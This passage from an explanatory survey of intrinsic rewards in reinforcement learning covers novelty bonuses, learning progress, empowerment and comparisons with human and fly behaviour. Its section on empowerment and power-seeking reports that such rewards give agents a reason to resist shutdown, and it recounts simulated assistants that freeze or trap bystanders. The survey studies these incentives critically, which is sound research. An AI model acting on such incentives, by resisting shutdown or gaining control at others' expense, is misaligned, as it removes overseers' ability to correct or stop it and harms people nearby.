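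The bonus did not help with plans whose rewards come much later. The level has six doors but only four keys, each usable once, and the last room lies behind two doors. The agent has to save two keys for the end, but opening the nearer doors earns points immediately, so it rarely saved them. Burda and colleagues also noticed that an agent that had collected all the points it could reliably get would often jump back and forth over a moving skull. Dangerous moments are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience, which may be why they kept earning a bonus.

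### Never Give Up and Agent57

Once the novelty bonus for a room has faded, the agent has no reason to go back, even if there is an unopened door on the far side. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by measuring novelty over both the current episode and the whole of training.

The first is the present episode. The agent keeps a memory of what it has seen since the episode began, and the reward is roughly 1/√n, where n counts the memories that resemble the present view. The memory is empty at the start of each episode, so a room the agent has entered in thousands of earlier episodes pays again on the first visit. The second period is the agent's whole lifetime. A factor α, computed from the error of random network distillation, is 1 when that error is average and rises by 1 for each standard deviation above average. The two combine as

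intrinsic reward = within-episode novelty × α, with α kept between 1 and 5

If a view resembles four memories from this episode, the first part is about 1/2. In a room familiar from earlier episodes, the reward stays at 1/2. If the predictor's error is two standard deviations above average, α is 3 and the reward is 1.5.

The agent decides which views resemble each other by comparing features from an inverse model like that of Pathak and colleagues. These features keep information about the agent's actions. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested them in mazes where every piece of wall changed colour at random at every step. An agent with random network distillation alone learned to avoid hitting walls, which would have ended the episode, but otherwise moved back and forth between two positions, because the changing colours made every view new. With the inverse-model features, the agent followed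 each branch to its end and then backtracked to the next.

The lifetime factor in the reward helps in some games and hurts in others. In a simplified version of the agent, removing it cut the score in Montezuma's Revenge from 8,700 to 3,000. In Pitfall!, where no earlier agent had scored above zero without human demonstrations or similar help, removing it raised the score from 9,400 to 15,200. The researchers suggest that rooms in Pitfall! look too much alike for a new one to earn a large lifetime bonus.

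In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) built on Never Give Up. Their agent, also called Agent57, uses the same novelty reward but selects its weight during training (the section on combining drives explains how). It was the first agent to score above the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. The benchmark is not very demanding in some games, and the agent needed 78 billion frames to pass it in the last one, Skiing. Later work reduced the amount of training needed. After a billion frames of the game Alien, Agent57 scored about 3,100 points, whereas MEME, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), scored about 83,700.

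The scores on Montezuma's Revenge give a rough history of these methods:

| Player | Score | Frames of play |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | |
| Pseudo-counts (2016) | 6,600 (one run) | 100 million |
| Standard agent without a bonus (2018) | 2,497 | about 2 billion |
| Random network distillation (2018) | 8,152 | about 2 billion |
| Never Give Up (2020) | 10,400 | 35 billion |
| Agent57 (2020) | 9,352 | at least 78 billion |

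The last two scores do not show that Agent57 was worse than Never Give Up at this game. When the Agent57 team reran Never Give Up, it averaged 19,094, but the three runs varied too much (plus or minus 12,628) to rank the two agents reliably. The scores also do not show that Never Give Up improved on simpler bonuses, because an agent with the same learning algorithm and only random network distillation as its bonus also scored 10,400.

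Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 use other tests, so their results do not fit on this scale. Quadros and colleagues used the DoorKey grid. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, compared 20 intrinsic rewards, including random network distillation and Never Give Up, in a simulated fruit fly. They measured how closely each agent's turns and internal activity matched those of real flies, rather than how well it explored. A reward for learning distinct skills produced the closest match overall, ahead of the novelty rewards.

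### Do the bonuses help in other games?

The agents in the table differ in their learning algorithms and training times as well as their bonuses. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) added each bonus to the same agent, tuned it on Montezuma's Revenge and trained every version for 200 million frames. They also trained the agent without a bonus, so that it explored only through occasional random moves.

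On Montezuma's Revenge the bonuses helped, and the pseudo-counts of 2016 did as well as the newer methods, reaching about 5,000 points. On the other five hard games the bonuses were generally no better than random moves, and on Gravitar random moves scored clearly higher. On easier games, where agents find rewards without special help, pseudo-counts usually lowered the score, while random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module matched random moves.

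The comparison put random network distillation at a disadvantage, because it did not handle the two rewards separately and used a tenth of the original training time. But the original experiments showed a similar pattern, with a large gain on Montezuma's Revenge and almost none on Gravitar or Solaris. Never Give Up's results also confirm that a bonus can hurt performance. A version with a single policy, which was always rewarded for novelty as well as points, lost at Pong by an average of 9 points, while the same learning algorithm without a bonus won by 21.

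Bellemare and colleagues had found a broader benefit in 2016. In their test on 60 games, a standard agent did not do much better than random play in 15 games, and adding pseudo-counts reduced this number to 10. The difference in findings may be because their agent was weaker than the one Taïga and colleagues used, and a better learning algorithm needs less help from a bonus. *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2020), the full version of the benchmark, also found little or no gain across the wider set of games. Its abstract warns about progress "obfuscated by good results on a single domain". The evidence supports using a novelty bonus where rewards are very rare, but not adding one by default.

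### Spreading time evenly

A count bonus fades as the agent explores. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, instead set a goal for the policy as a whole, which is to spread the agent's time as evenly as possible over all states. They measure evenness by the *state entropy*:

H = −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s)

where d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. The visits in the five-room table have an entropy of 0.96 bits. Equal time in all five rooms would give log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the maximum.

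Their method builds up a mixture of policies:

1. Estimate how much time the current mixture spends in each state.
2. Give each state a reward of about log₂(1/d(s)). In the table, room A would pay 0.4 bits and room D 7 bits. Room E would pay an infinite amount, so the method adds a small constant to every share.
3. Train a new policy on these rewards and add it to the mixture with a small weight.
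4. Repeat.

At the start of each run, the agent picks one policy from the mixture at random and follows it throughout. The small weight in step 3 matters because the new policy may do nothing but go straight to room E. Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture can get arbitrarily close to the highest achievable entropy, provided the estimates and the newly trained policies are good enough.

A mixture of policies can visit states evenly on average even if each run stays in one part of the maze. *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (2023) therefore aims for an even spread within one run. In its example, the best path crosses every state once in the first 15 steps. Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, compute a high-entropy policy without repeatedly running it to see which states it visits. They tested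 this only in deterministic grid worlds.

The usefulness of an even spread over states depends on how states are defined. Suppose room E contains the television from the previous section, with its eight random pictures, and each picture counts as a separate state. The maze then has twelve states, eight of them in front of the television, and an agent that maximizes the entropy of its state visits would spend two thirds of its time there.

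### New but predictable, familiar but unpredictable

Novelty and surprise often go together, but two cases from the games separate them.

An agent can predict a timer on the screen exactly by subtracting one second from the last reading, even if it has never seen the new reading before. The surprisal is then zero, but with a bonus based on visit counts the agent still receives the full amount because the image is new. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that the timer in Pitfall! misled their agent in this way, because the timer multiplied the number of different images within a single room.

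Rewards for surprise can stay high even in states the agent has visited many times. Burda and colleagues trained an agent in Montezuma's Revenge by rewarding it for errors in predicting the next image. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so no model could predict whether an agent at the boundary between two rooms would cross on its next step. The agent kept moving back and forth between two familiar rooms and scored 400 points. Random network distillation gives little reward for this behaviour because its predictor has already learned to copy the target network's output for both rooms.

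## Competence as reward for improvement and control

Researchers have turned Robert White's idea of competence into two quite different rewards. *Learning progress* pays the agent for getting better at predicting or doing something. *Empowerment* pays it for being in a position to influence what it later observes. A robot that has mastered every tool in a workshop earns no more learning progress there, but its empowerment stays high as long as it has the tools. (MicroPsi, an architecture that a later section covers, has a competence need of its own.)

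### Learning progress

A reward for surprise fails in front of the noisy television because the agent's prediction error never falls. Learning progress pays for the fall in the error:

learning progress = earlier error − recent error

Each error is an average over several attempts. At the television the two errors stay about equal, so the agent earns nothing by watching. If the agent is practising a skill, the success rate takes the place of the error:

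learning progress = recent success rate − earlier success rate

Suppose a robot arm has tested itself twenty times on each of three tasks:

| Task | Successes in the first ten tests | Successes in the last ten tests | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point in the air | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Push a cube that is too far away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lift a cube to a target | 3 | 6 | 0.3 |

A robot arm may have one task it has mastered, one cube it cannot reach, and another cube it is learning to lift. If the arm is rewarded for progress, only lifting earns reward, because that is the only task at which it is improving. A reward for error would send the arm to the cube it cannot reach, and a reward for success would keep it at the task it has mastered. Once the arm lifts the cube every time, its progress on that task is zero too, and it does better to practise something else.

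Oudeyer and Kaplan developed this reward for robots in the 2000s, using errors in predicting what the robot would sense next. A robot with a single running average for everything it does would earn rewards it does not deserve. It could watch the television for a while and then turn to a blank wall, and its average error would drop although it had learned nothing. One remedy, which Oudeyer and his colleagues used in 2007, is to divide the possible situations into regions and measure progress within each region. According to Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, later robots that practised where their progress was greatest learned skills such as tool use in a few dozen hours. (Whether people choose activities in this way is a question for a later section.)

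### Agents that set their own goals

An agent can only make progress on a skill if it has something to practise. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls agents that generate their own goals and learning signals *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end".

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, built such an agent for a simulated robot arm with two cubes on a table. It has four kinds of goal: reaching a point, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, picking a cube up and placing it at a target, and stacking one cube on the other. Before each episode it picks a kind of goal with probability

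p(kind i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| / Σ|LP|

where N is the number of kinds, LPᵢ is the learning progress on kind i, and ε is the share of choices made at random. With ε = 0.3, the arm in the table would practise lifting 80% of the time and each of the other two tasks 10% of the time. The agent then picks a target position at random and tries to achieve it. While it tries, its reward is 0 if the goal is met and −1 otherwise. Learning progress thus decides what the agent practises, and an ordinary goal reward teaches it how.

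The vertical bars denote absolute value, so the agent practises as much when a success rate is falling as when it is rising. To measure its success rates, the agent runs one episode in ten without exploratory moves. It also learns from failures by treating the result it achieved as if it had been the goal. For example, a push that sent the cube to the wrong spot is reused as a successful attempt to push it to that spot.

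In the run that Colas and colleagues show in detail, the arm learned to reach, then to push, then to pick and place, and finally to stack, without being given this order. After about 80,000 episodes it began to fail at picking and placing, which it had already learned. Progress was measured as the absolute change in competence, so the drop counted as progress and the agent went back to practising that task.

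In another test, the researchers shifted the arm's perception of one cube partway through training. The agent recovered 95% of its earlier performance after 43,000 episodes, while a version that chose kinds of goal at random took 78,000. Using learning progress to choose goals also helped when up to seven kinds of impossible goal were added, such as pushing cubes that were out of reach. With all seven, the random version spends only four of every eleven attempts on goals it can achieve.

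The agent sets its own goals only by choosing from a predefined set. Colas and colleagues defined the kinds of goal, the possible targets and the tests for success, and they list learning these from experience as future work. How an agent measures its progress also matters. Colas and colleagues cite a 2018 agent by Veeriah and colleagues that computed progress from errors in its value estimates and did no better than one that chose goals at random.

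### Why progress is hard to measure

An agent cannot measure in advance how much it will improve by practising a goal, so most methods assume that past progress will continue.

Past progress is hard to measure from a few attempts. Suppose the arm succeeds at some task half the time and never improves. If the agent compares two sets of ten tests, their success rates will differ by an average of 0.18 through luck alone, and a rule that ignores the sign of the difference will count this as progress. With a hundred tests in each set, the average difference falls to about 0.06, but the older tests then measure a policy the agent has since replaced. Colas and colleagues note that their estimate lags in this way, so the agent keeps practising skills it has already mastered.

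This gets worse as the number of goals grows. Testing 25,000 goals ten times each takes 250,000 episodes, and the agent would have to repeat the tests throughout training. It could instead update its estimate for a goal only when it practises that goal, but then it would miss any improvement that came from practising similar goals. Researchers often avoid these problems by sorting the goals into groups by hand and measuring progress for each group. This hides differences within a group and ignores any effect that practice in one group has on another.

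MAGELLAN, a method by Gaven and colleagues, uses a language model to generalise estimates of learning progress across goals. The agent is a small language model that acts in a text game called Little-Zoo, where it can pick up objects and grow plants and animals. A second version of the same model takes a goal as input and predicts the agent's probability of success. MAGELLAN keeps old copies of this predictor and measures learning progress on a goal as the difference between the current copy's prediction and an old copy's. Because a language model represents goals with similar meanings in similar ways, the result of one attempt also changes the predictions for related goals.

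Gaven and colleagues trained agents on 25,000 goals, of which 20,000 were impossible. For example, an agent cannot grow a lion in a scene without water, because it must first grow plants, which need water. Of the possible goals, 4,000 involved picking something up, 800 growing a plant, 175 growing a herbivore and only 25 growing a carnivore. Among the methods without hand-made goal groups, only MAGELLAN reached a 90% success rate in all four categories within 500,000 episodes. A method that kept a separate record for each goal never mastered growing carnivores.

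A method with hand-made groups of goals learned faster than MAGELLAN. It had a large advantage because the researchers had put all the impossible goals into one group, so the agent could dismiss four fifths of its goals after trying a few. MAGELLAN started by picking goals at random, which leads to a carnivore goal once in a thousand tries. Learning progress can't guide the choice at this stage, because a goal the agent has never achieved looks the same as an impossible one.

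MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average for goals the agents had not trained on. The average error was 0.09 when goals were grouped by hand and 0.53 when each goal had a separate record, with every new goal starting at zero. MAGELLAN's error was much larger, at 0.30, for goals involving carnivores. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from this small model and controlled game to open-ended learning in the real world.

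### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, describe a motive to be prepared and keep one's options open, which does not depend on any particular goal. For example, most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, had earlier proposed a measure of this motive. They observed that sugar around a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money in a person's bank account all give the organism more options, and they looked for one quantity that covers all three.

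Their answer treats the world as a communication channel. The agent "sends" a sequence of n actions and "receives" an observation at the end. Its empowerment in state s is the largest amount of information that the observation can carry about the actions:

empowerment(s) = max I(actions; observation | s)

I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits by which seeing the observation reduces the uncertainty about which actions the agent took. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, including random ones. If a switch reliably turns a lamp on or off, an agent that can see the lamp has 1 bit of empowerment. If the switch does the opposite of what it should one time in ten, the agent has 0.53 bits, and if the lamp flickers regardless of the switch, the agent has none.

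The calculation is simple in a world without chance. Every action sequence then leads to one definite outcome, and Salge and colleagues show that empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes:

empowerment(s) = log₂(number of reachable states)

In one example, an agent on a five-by-five grid can move in four directions or stay where it is, and it observes only its own position. From the centre, the 25 possible sequences of two actions lead to 13 different cells, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. From a corner, they lead to only 6 cells, which gives 2.58 bits.

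| Actions ahead | Corner | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |
| 4 | 15 cells, 3.91 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |
| 8 | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |

An agent rewarded for two-step empowerment therefore moves to the centre. With eight steps, it can get from any cell to any other, so all cells give the same reward and the agent has no reason to prefer one. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because no place is better than another for an agent that can do everything. The designer therefore has to choose the number of steps carefully. In a ten-by-ten maze with inner walls, Salge and colleagues report five-step values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to 11 to 46 reachable cells.

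Empowerment depends just as much on the choice of sensors. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can push. If the agent observes where the box is, its empowerment is highest near the box, because there it can change the box's position as well as its own. If it can't observe the box, all positions have the same empowerment. A box that the agent can't push lowers the empowerment of the cells around it, because it blocks the agent's movement.

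Empowerment gives an agent a way to rank states once it knows how its world works. It doesn't reward exploration or fade with repetition, and Salge and colleagues recommend it as a complement to curiosity. A television that shows eight pictures at random gives the agent no empowerment because the agent can't affect it. A remote control with one button for each picture would give the agent log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, even if it had seen the pictures many times and had no use for them.

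### Estimating empowerment from images

The exact calculation has to go through all action sequences. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of length five and almost ten million of length ten. The number of states is an even bigger problem for an agent with a camera, since there are about 10^120 different black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with a guessing game between neural networks. One network, ω, proposes action sequences. Another, q, sees the states before and after a sequence and guesses which actions led from one to the other. This is the job of the inverse model in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, extended to several actions. The better q can guess, the more of a trace the actions have left, and the mutual information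 is always at least

H(actions) + E[log₂ q(actions | state before, state after)]

where H is the entropy of the proposed sequences and E is the average over the agent's experience. Suppose ω picks evenly among four sequences, so that H is 2 bits. If the four lead to four different places, a well-trained q gives the right sequence a probability of 1, and the estimate is 2 + 0 = 2 bits. If they lead to only two places, the best q can do is 1/2, and the estimate is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. An untrained q that gives every sequence 1/4 yields an estimate of zero. The formula can therefore underestimate the mutual information but not overestimate it. (This is called a *variational* bound, because the method improves it by varying q.) The method trains q to guess better and ω to propose sequences that are easier to tell apart, and the estimate approaches the empowerment.

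In small rooms where empowerment could be calculated exactly, the estimates from images peaked in the same places as the exact values: the middle of a large room, the middle of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors between two rooms. Mohamed and Rezende then tried larger problems, with empowerment over a horizon of five actions as the only reward. In two rooms separated by a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door. In a maze filling with lava, the agent built a wall to keep the lava out. In a simulation with a predator that moved the agent to a random place whenever it caught it, the agent learned to stay away from the predator. The agents avoided these dangers without a reward for staying alive because an agent that lava or a predator can send elsewhere has less control over where it ends up.

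### Rewards for distinct skills

Later methods use the same guessing game to teach an agent a set of different skills. At the start of an episode, the program draws a random label z, say a number from 1 to 4, and gives it to the policy as an extra input. A second network q then guesses the label from the states the agent visits. One common form of the reward is

reward = log₂ q(z | state) − log₂ p(z)

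where p(z) is the probability of drawing the label, here 1/4. At first the policy ignores the label and q can only guess at random, so the reward is zero. If the agent comes to visit a different corner of the grid for each label, q becomes certain and the reward rises to 2 bits. If two labels share a corner, the reward there is only 1 bit, so the agent has an incentive to separate them.

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that researchers sometimes confuse this reward with empowerment. In their example, a hiker's *potential empowerment*, the quantity that Klyubin and colleagues defined, is highest at the top of a mountain, where he could take any of several trails. His *effective empowerment* measures how much his actual choices determine where he ends up, so it is high only if he takes different trails on different days. Skill-learning methods increase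 effective empowerment from a given starting point, but they do not send the agent to the places where it would have the most options.

In one experiment by Ji and colleagues, the agent starts in a hallway with a key that opens other parts of a grid. Under a policy that maximises potential empowerment, the agent fetches the key first and then goes to the middle of the grid, where it can learn the largest number of distinguishable skills.

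Salge and colleagues conjectured that empowerment helps an agent with a wide range of later goals, and Ji and colleagues prove a limited version of this. In their setup, an agent that has already learned its skills finds out what the reward is and picks the best skill for it. If there are finitely many states and each state's reward is drawn at random from the same distribution, the agent's average reward is at least a fixed multiple of the mutual information between skills and outcomes. This lower bound can't be used to rank states. In their example, a state with two clearly separate outcomes has more empowerment than a state with three overlapping ones, but the second state is the better place to wait for an unknown reward.

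The guarantee does not hold in continuous spaces. A robot that can reliably place its fingertip at any of 1,000 points within a millimetre has about 10 bits of empowerment, but if rewards change gradually with position, all 1,000 points are worth almost the same. The guarantee also fails if some states are more likely to matter than others, because empowerment counts all distinguishable outcomes equally. Both conditions hold for most real tasks, so high empowerment is weak evidence that an agent is well prepared for them.

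### Is a reward for control a reward for power?

Rewarding empowerment led agents to fetch keys and build walls against lava, as their designers hoped. It also gives an agent a reason to resist being switched off, because an agent that is switched off has no influence on anything. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death and mention the resulting "natural drive for death aversion" as an advantage of the theory, but this drive is a drawback for anyone who may need to switch the agent off.

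Even without empowerment in its reward function, an agent may be rewarded for keeping its options open. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that, under certain conditions, most other reward functions also favour this. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best reward the agent could obtain from there. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

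The proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent can go left, where it will be switched off permanently, or right, where it can settle in either of two rooms. The three final states give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step, in some order, and the agent maximises its long-run average reward. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and in the other four the agent should go right. More generally, for each reward function that makes being switched off optimal, swapping the rewards of that state and one of the rooms gives another that makes going right optimal. If going right leads to thousands of final states, as avoiding a ghost does in Pac-Man, only a tiny minority of reward functions make an early death optimal.

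The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's policy is optimal. Trained agents rarely are.
- The world has finitely many states, and the agent observes them fully.
- The options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other, as the two rooms contain a copy of the single switched-off state.
- "Most" means most of the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, with each counted equally.
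- The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward, or, by extension, agents that discount future rewards very little.

The fourth assumption matters most in practice because designers do not pick reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but add that reward functions that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. They also give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect an incentive to seek power in many environments, but it doesn't show that any particular trained agent will act on that incentive.

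Power in this sense is not the same as empowerment, and Turner and colleagues describe cases where the two differ. It is closer to Ji and colleagues' measure of how well an agent could adapt to a random reward. But the objection to empowerment as a reward doesn't depend on the theorem, because an agent rewarded for having more control has a reason to seek it, whatever its other goals are. How much this affects others depends on the situation. Salge and colleagues report simulations with several agents, each maximising its own empowerment. In some, one agent could gain empowerment only by reducing another's, while in others all the agents ended up with high empowerment.

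### Rewarding an assistant for someone else's control

One reply to the objection is to reward an AI assistant for the empowerment of the person it helps. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes several such assistants from 2020 onwards. The approach is appealing because the assistant does not have to work out what the person wants. It can clear a path or unlock a door because this gives the person more options, and it has no reason to increase its own control unless this increases the person's.

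Yang and colleagues tested how an assistant rewarded for its user's empowerment affects other people. Their simulations place a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goals, which the assistant isn't told. The assistant is rewarded for the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps, and the bystander's empowerment plays no part in its training. Yang and colleagues say that the assistant *disempowers* the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment over the episode than with an assistant that acts at random. For comparison, they trained a second kind of assistant to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often each kind disempowered the bystander in 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

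| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two kinds of assistant could be due to chance in the first two rows, but are too large for that in the last two. Rewarding the user's empowerment was therefore the safer objective for bystanders when the assistant was powerful, though it still harmed them in more than a quarter of layouts.

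The assistants harmed the bystander in different ways. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because that didn't help the user. Assistants that inferred goals often froze the bystander to keep it out of the user's way. Assistants rewarded for empowerment had less reason to freeze it, probably because they calculated empowerment on the assumption that the bystander would move at random.

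These percentages depend on the comparison with a random assistant, which also moves boxes and, in the last row, presumably sometimes freezes the bystander. They measure how often the bystander lost some control, not how much. The grid is also tiny, and neither the user nor the bystander adapts to the assistant.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original reward had led to disempowerment, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues see no objective way to choose the weights. An assistant would also need to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

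## Do these formulas describe people and animals?

A reward can make a program explore well without resembling anything that motivates a person or an animal. Researchers look for a resemblance by comparing the formulas with people's choices, or by training simulated animals on the rewards and comparing those animals with real ones.

### Choosing what to learn

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested learning progress on 382 people with an online game about four families of monsters. On each turn, a player picked a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in a single feature, which determined the food. The second family also varied in a feature that didn't affect the food, and in the third the food depended on two features together. In the fourth,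 the food was random, so nobody could learn to predict it.

After 15 practice turns with each family, players had 250 turns to spend as they liked. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. These players spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. The rest, who had no instructions to learn, spent 33% of their turns on the easiest family and 23% on the random one.

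Ten and colleagues then described each player's choices with the formula

utility = w₁ × success rate + w₂ × learning progress

Both quantities come from the player's last 15 turns with a family. The success rate is the share of correct guesses, and learning progress is the rise in that share from the first part of those turns to the second. The model is more likely to choose a family with a higher utility. The researchers fitted the weights w₁ and w₂ separately for each player.

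Suppose a player guesses right half the time in the random family and 70% of the time in the third family, where the rate has risen from 60% to 80%. With weights of −1 on success rate and 0 on progress, the random family has the higher utility (−0.5 against −0.7). With weights of 0 and 1, the third family does (0.2 against 0). A player who prefers difficulty can therefore end up choosing the unlearnable task, which a player who prefers progress would avoid.

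For 71% of the players with instructions and 74% of those without, the formula with both terms fitted better than one with a single term, even after a penalty for the extra weight. Among players whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out low success rates. (Some of this gap may be due to ability, since fast learners have more progress to follow.)

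The better fit means that progress helps to predict choices, but not every player sought it. The normalised weight on progress averaged only 0.08 without instructions and 0.06 with them, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both groups. Many players must therefore have had negative weights, so they tended to avoid the families at which they were improving.

The game was a poor test of novelty because a family's familiarity depended only on how often the player had chosen it, so a novelty term would have used past choices to explain later ones. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars found that people stayed longer in an environment while they were learning more there, and chose the next one by how much progress they expected and how new it looked.

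These studies also leave open which version of learning progress people might use. *The Curious U* (2025) points out that several algorithms count as progress-based. In the formula of Ten and colleagues, a player with a positive weight on progress becomes less likely to choose a family when the success rate on it falls. The robot arm of Colas and colleagues used absolute values, so a falling success rate led to more practice. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, prefer the absolute version and call for experiments to tell the alternatives apart.

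### Playing Crafter without a goal

Four families of monsters give people little to explore. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) used Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players look for food and water, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The researchers let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play for up to 20 minutes, with no goal and no visible score. The adults took more than 2,700 actions on average and the children more than 1,300.

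The researchers counted each player's achievements, such as making a wooden pickaxe, and also scored the players on three quantities from the previous sections:

- *Entropy* measured how evenly a player's time was spread over different states. A state consisted of what the player was facing, what the player was carrying and any recent gain in health, food, water or energy.
- *Information gain* was a simplified version based on counts. With logarithms to base 2, the first try of an action in a given state counts as 1, the second as 0.58 and the tenth as 0.14. The score was the average per action.
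- *Empowerment* looked one action ahead. It measured how much the player's choice of action affected the next state, judging by what that player had experienced so far, and added this up over all states.

Adults who scored higher on entropy, empowerment or information gain also tended to have more achievements. Among children, this was true only of entropy and empowerment. These correlations were significant at the 5% level. The result for information gain is the least secure, because Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had reported no significant correlation for it in either group, in a preprint with the same numbers of adults and children.

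Adults scored higher than children on entropy and empowerment and reached more achievements, but the two groups had similar information gain. Children apparently tried as many new things per action as adults, but fewer of those things worked. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that adults are better at guessing which actions will have an effect.

Children also talked to themselves roughly twice as much as adults, and 21% of their remarks expressed a goal ("I need meat!"), compared with 10% for adults. Among the ten children who talked enough for the analysis, those who voiced goals more often had more achievements per life in the game (correlation 0.80). That would fit the idea behind autotelic agents, which set their own goals, but the sample is very small, and keen players may talk about goals more.

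During play, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may guide exploration at first and control later, once players have seen most of what is easy to reach. However, the artificial agents in the study showed the same pattern, though none was rewarded for empowerment. Part of the rise may be due to how empowerment was measured, because every state in which a player learns what the actions do can add to the total.

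The measures also overlap with the achievements they are supposed to explain. For example, making a pickaxe is an achievement, but it also adds a new item to the player's inventory, which creates new states and tends to raise entropy. People who played longer had more opportunities to increase both their achievements and their entropy.

The researchers could check the method on the agents because they knew the agents' rewards. They trained 13 agents on a reward for entropy, 13 on a novelty reward meant to encourage information gain, and 13 on a reward for achievements, each for a million steps. The agents with the entropy reward had the lowest entropy of the three groups. Those with the achievement reward had about as much entropy and empowerment as those with the novelty reward. Anyone inferring the rewards from these scores would have got them wrong.

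Lidayan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The entropy reward depended on the agents' detailed view of the game, in which a tree in a different place counts as something new. The researchers' measure ignored such details. The results for people have the same problem, because nobody knows which differences between states matter to a player.

### Twenty rewards and nine flies

Researchers can train a simulated animal on a formula, rather than score real animals on it, and look for the same behaviour. Kutscher and colleagues did this with 20 intrinsic rewards and recordings of nine fruit flies. Each fly had walked on a floating ball in the dark with its head held still. Activity in one region of its brain weakly predicted whether it would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

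Every tenth of a second, the simulated fly chose one of seven movements: walking forward, four kinds of turn, stopping or grooming. Kutscher and colleagues trained a policy on each reward alone, then recorded nine half-hour runs on a simulated ball. Nine of the 20 policies never turned or turned in only one direction. For the other 11, the researchers measured how accurately a statistical model could predict the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead. They tested predictions first from internal activity (in the brain region or the policy's network) and then from the fly's movements alone. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

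| | Accuracy from internal activity | Accuracy from movements | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1.10 |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 1.10 |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% | 0.99 |

DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need") is the reward for distinct skills from the previous section, with 50 possible labels. Kutscher and colleagues judged it the best overall fit, but it matched the flies only on the ratio of the two accuracies. Never Give Up, which rewards novelty, came much closer to the flies on each accuracy. The researchers consider the ratio important because a policy that keeps turning the same way is easy to predict without looking inside it.

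Two other comparisons favoured DIAYN. In the flies' brains, the difference in activity between the left and right sides correlated with turning (0.19), and the sum correlated with forward speed (0.43). A similar pair of signals in the DIAYN network had correlations of 0.15 and 0.41, while the best pair in an untrained network reached only 0.02 and 0.11.

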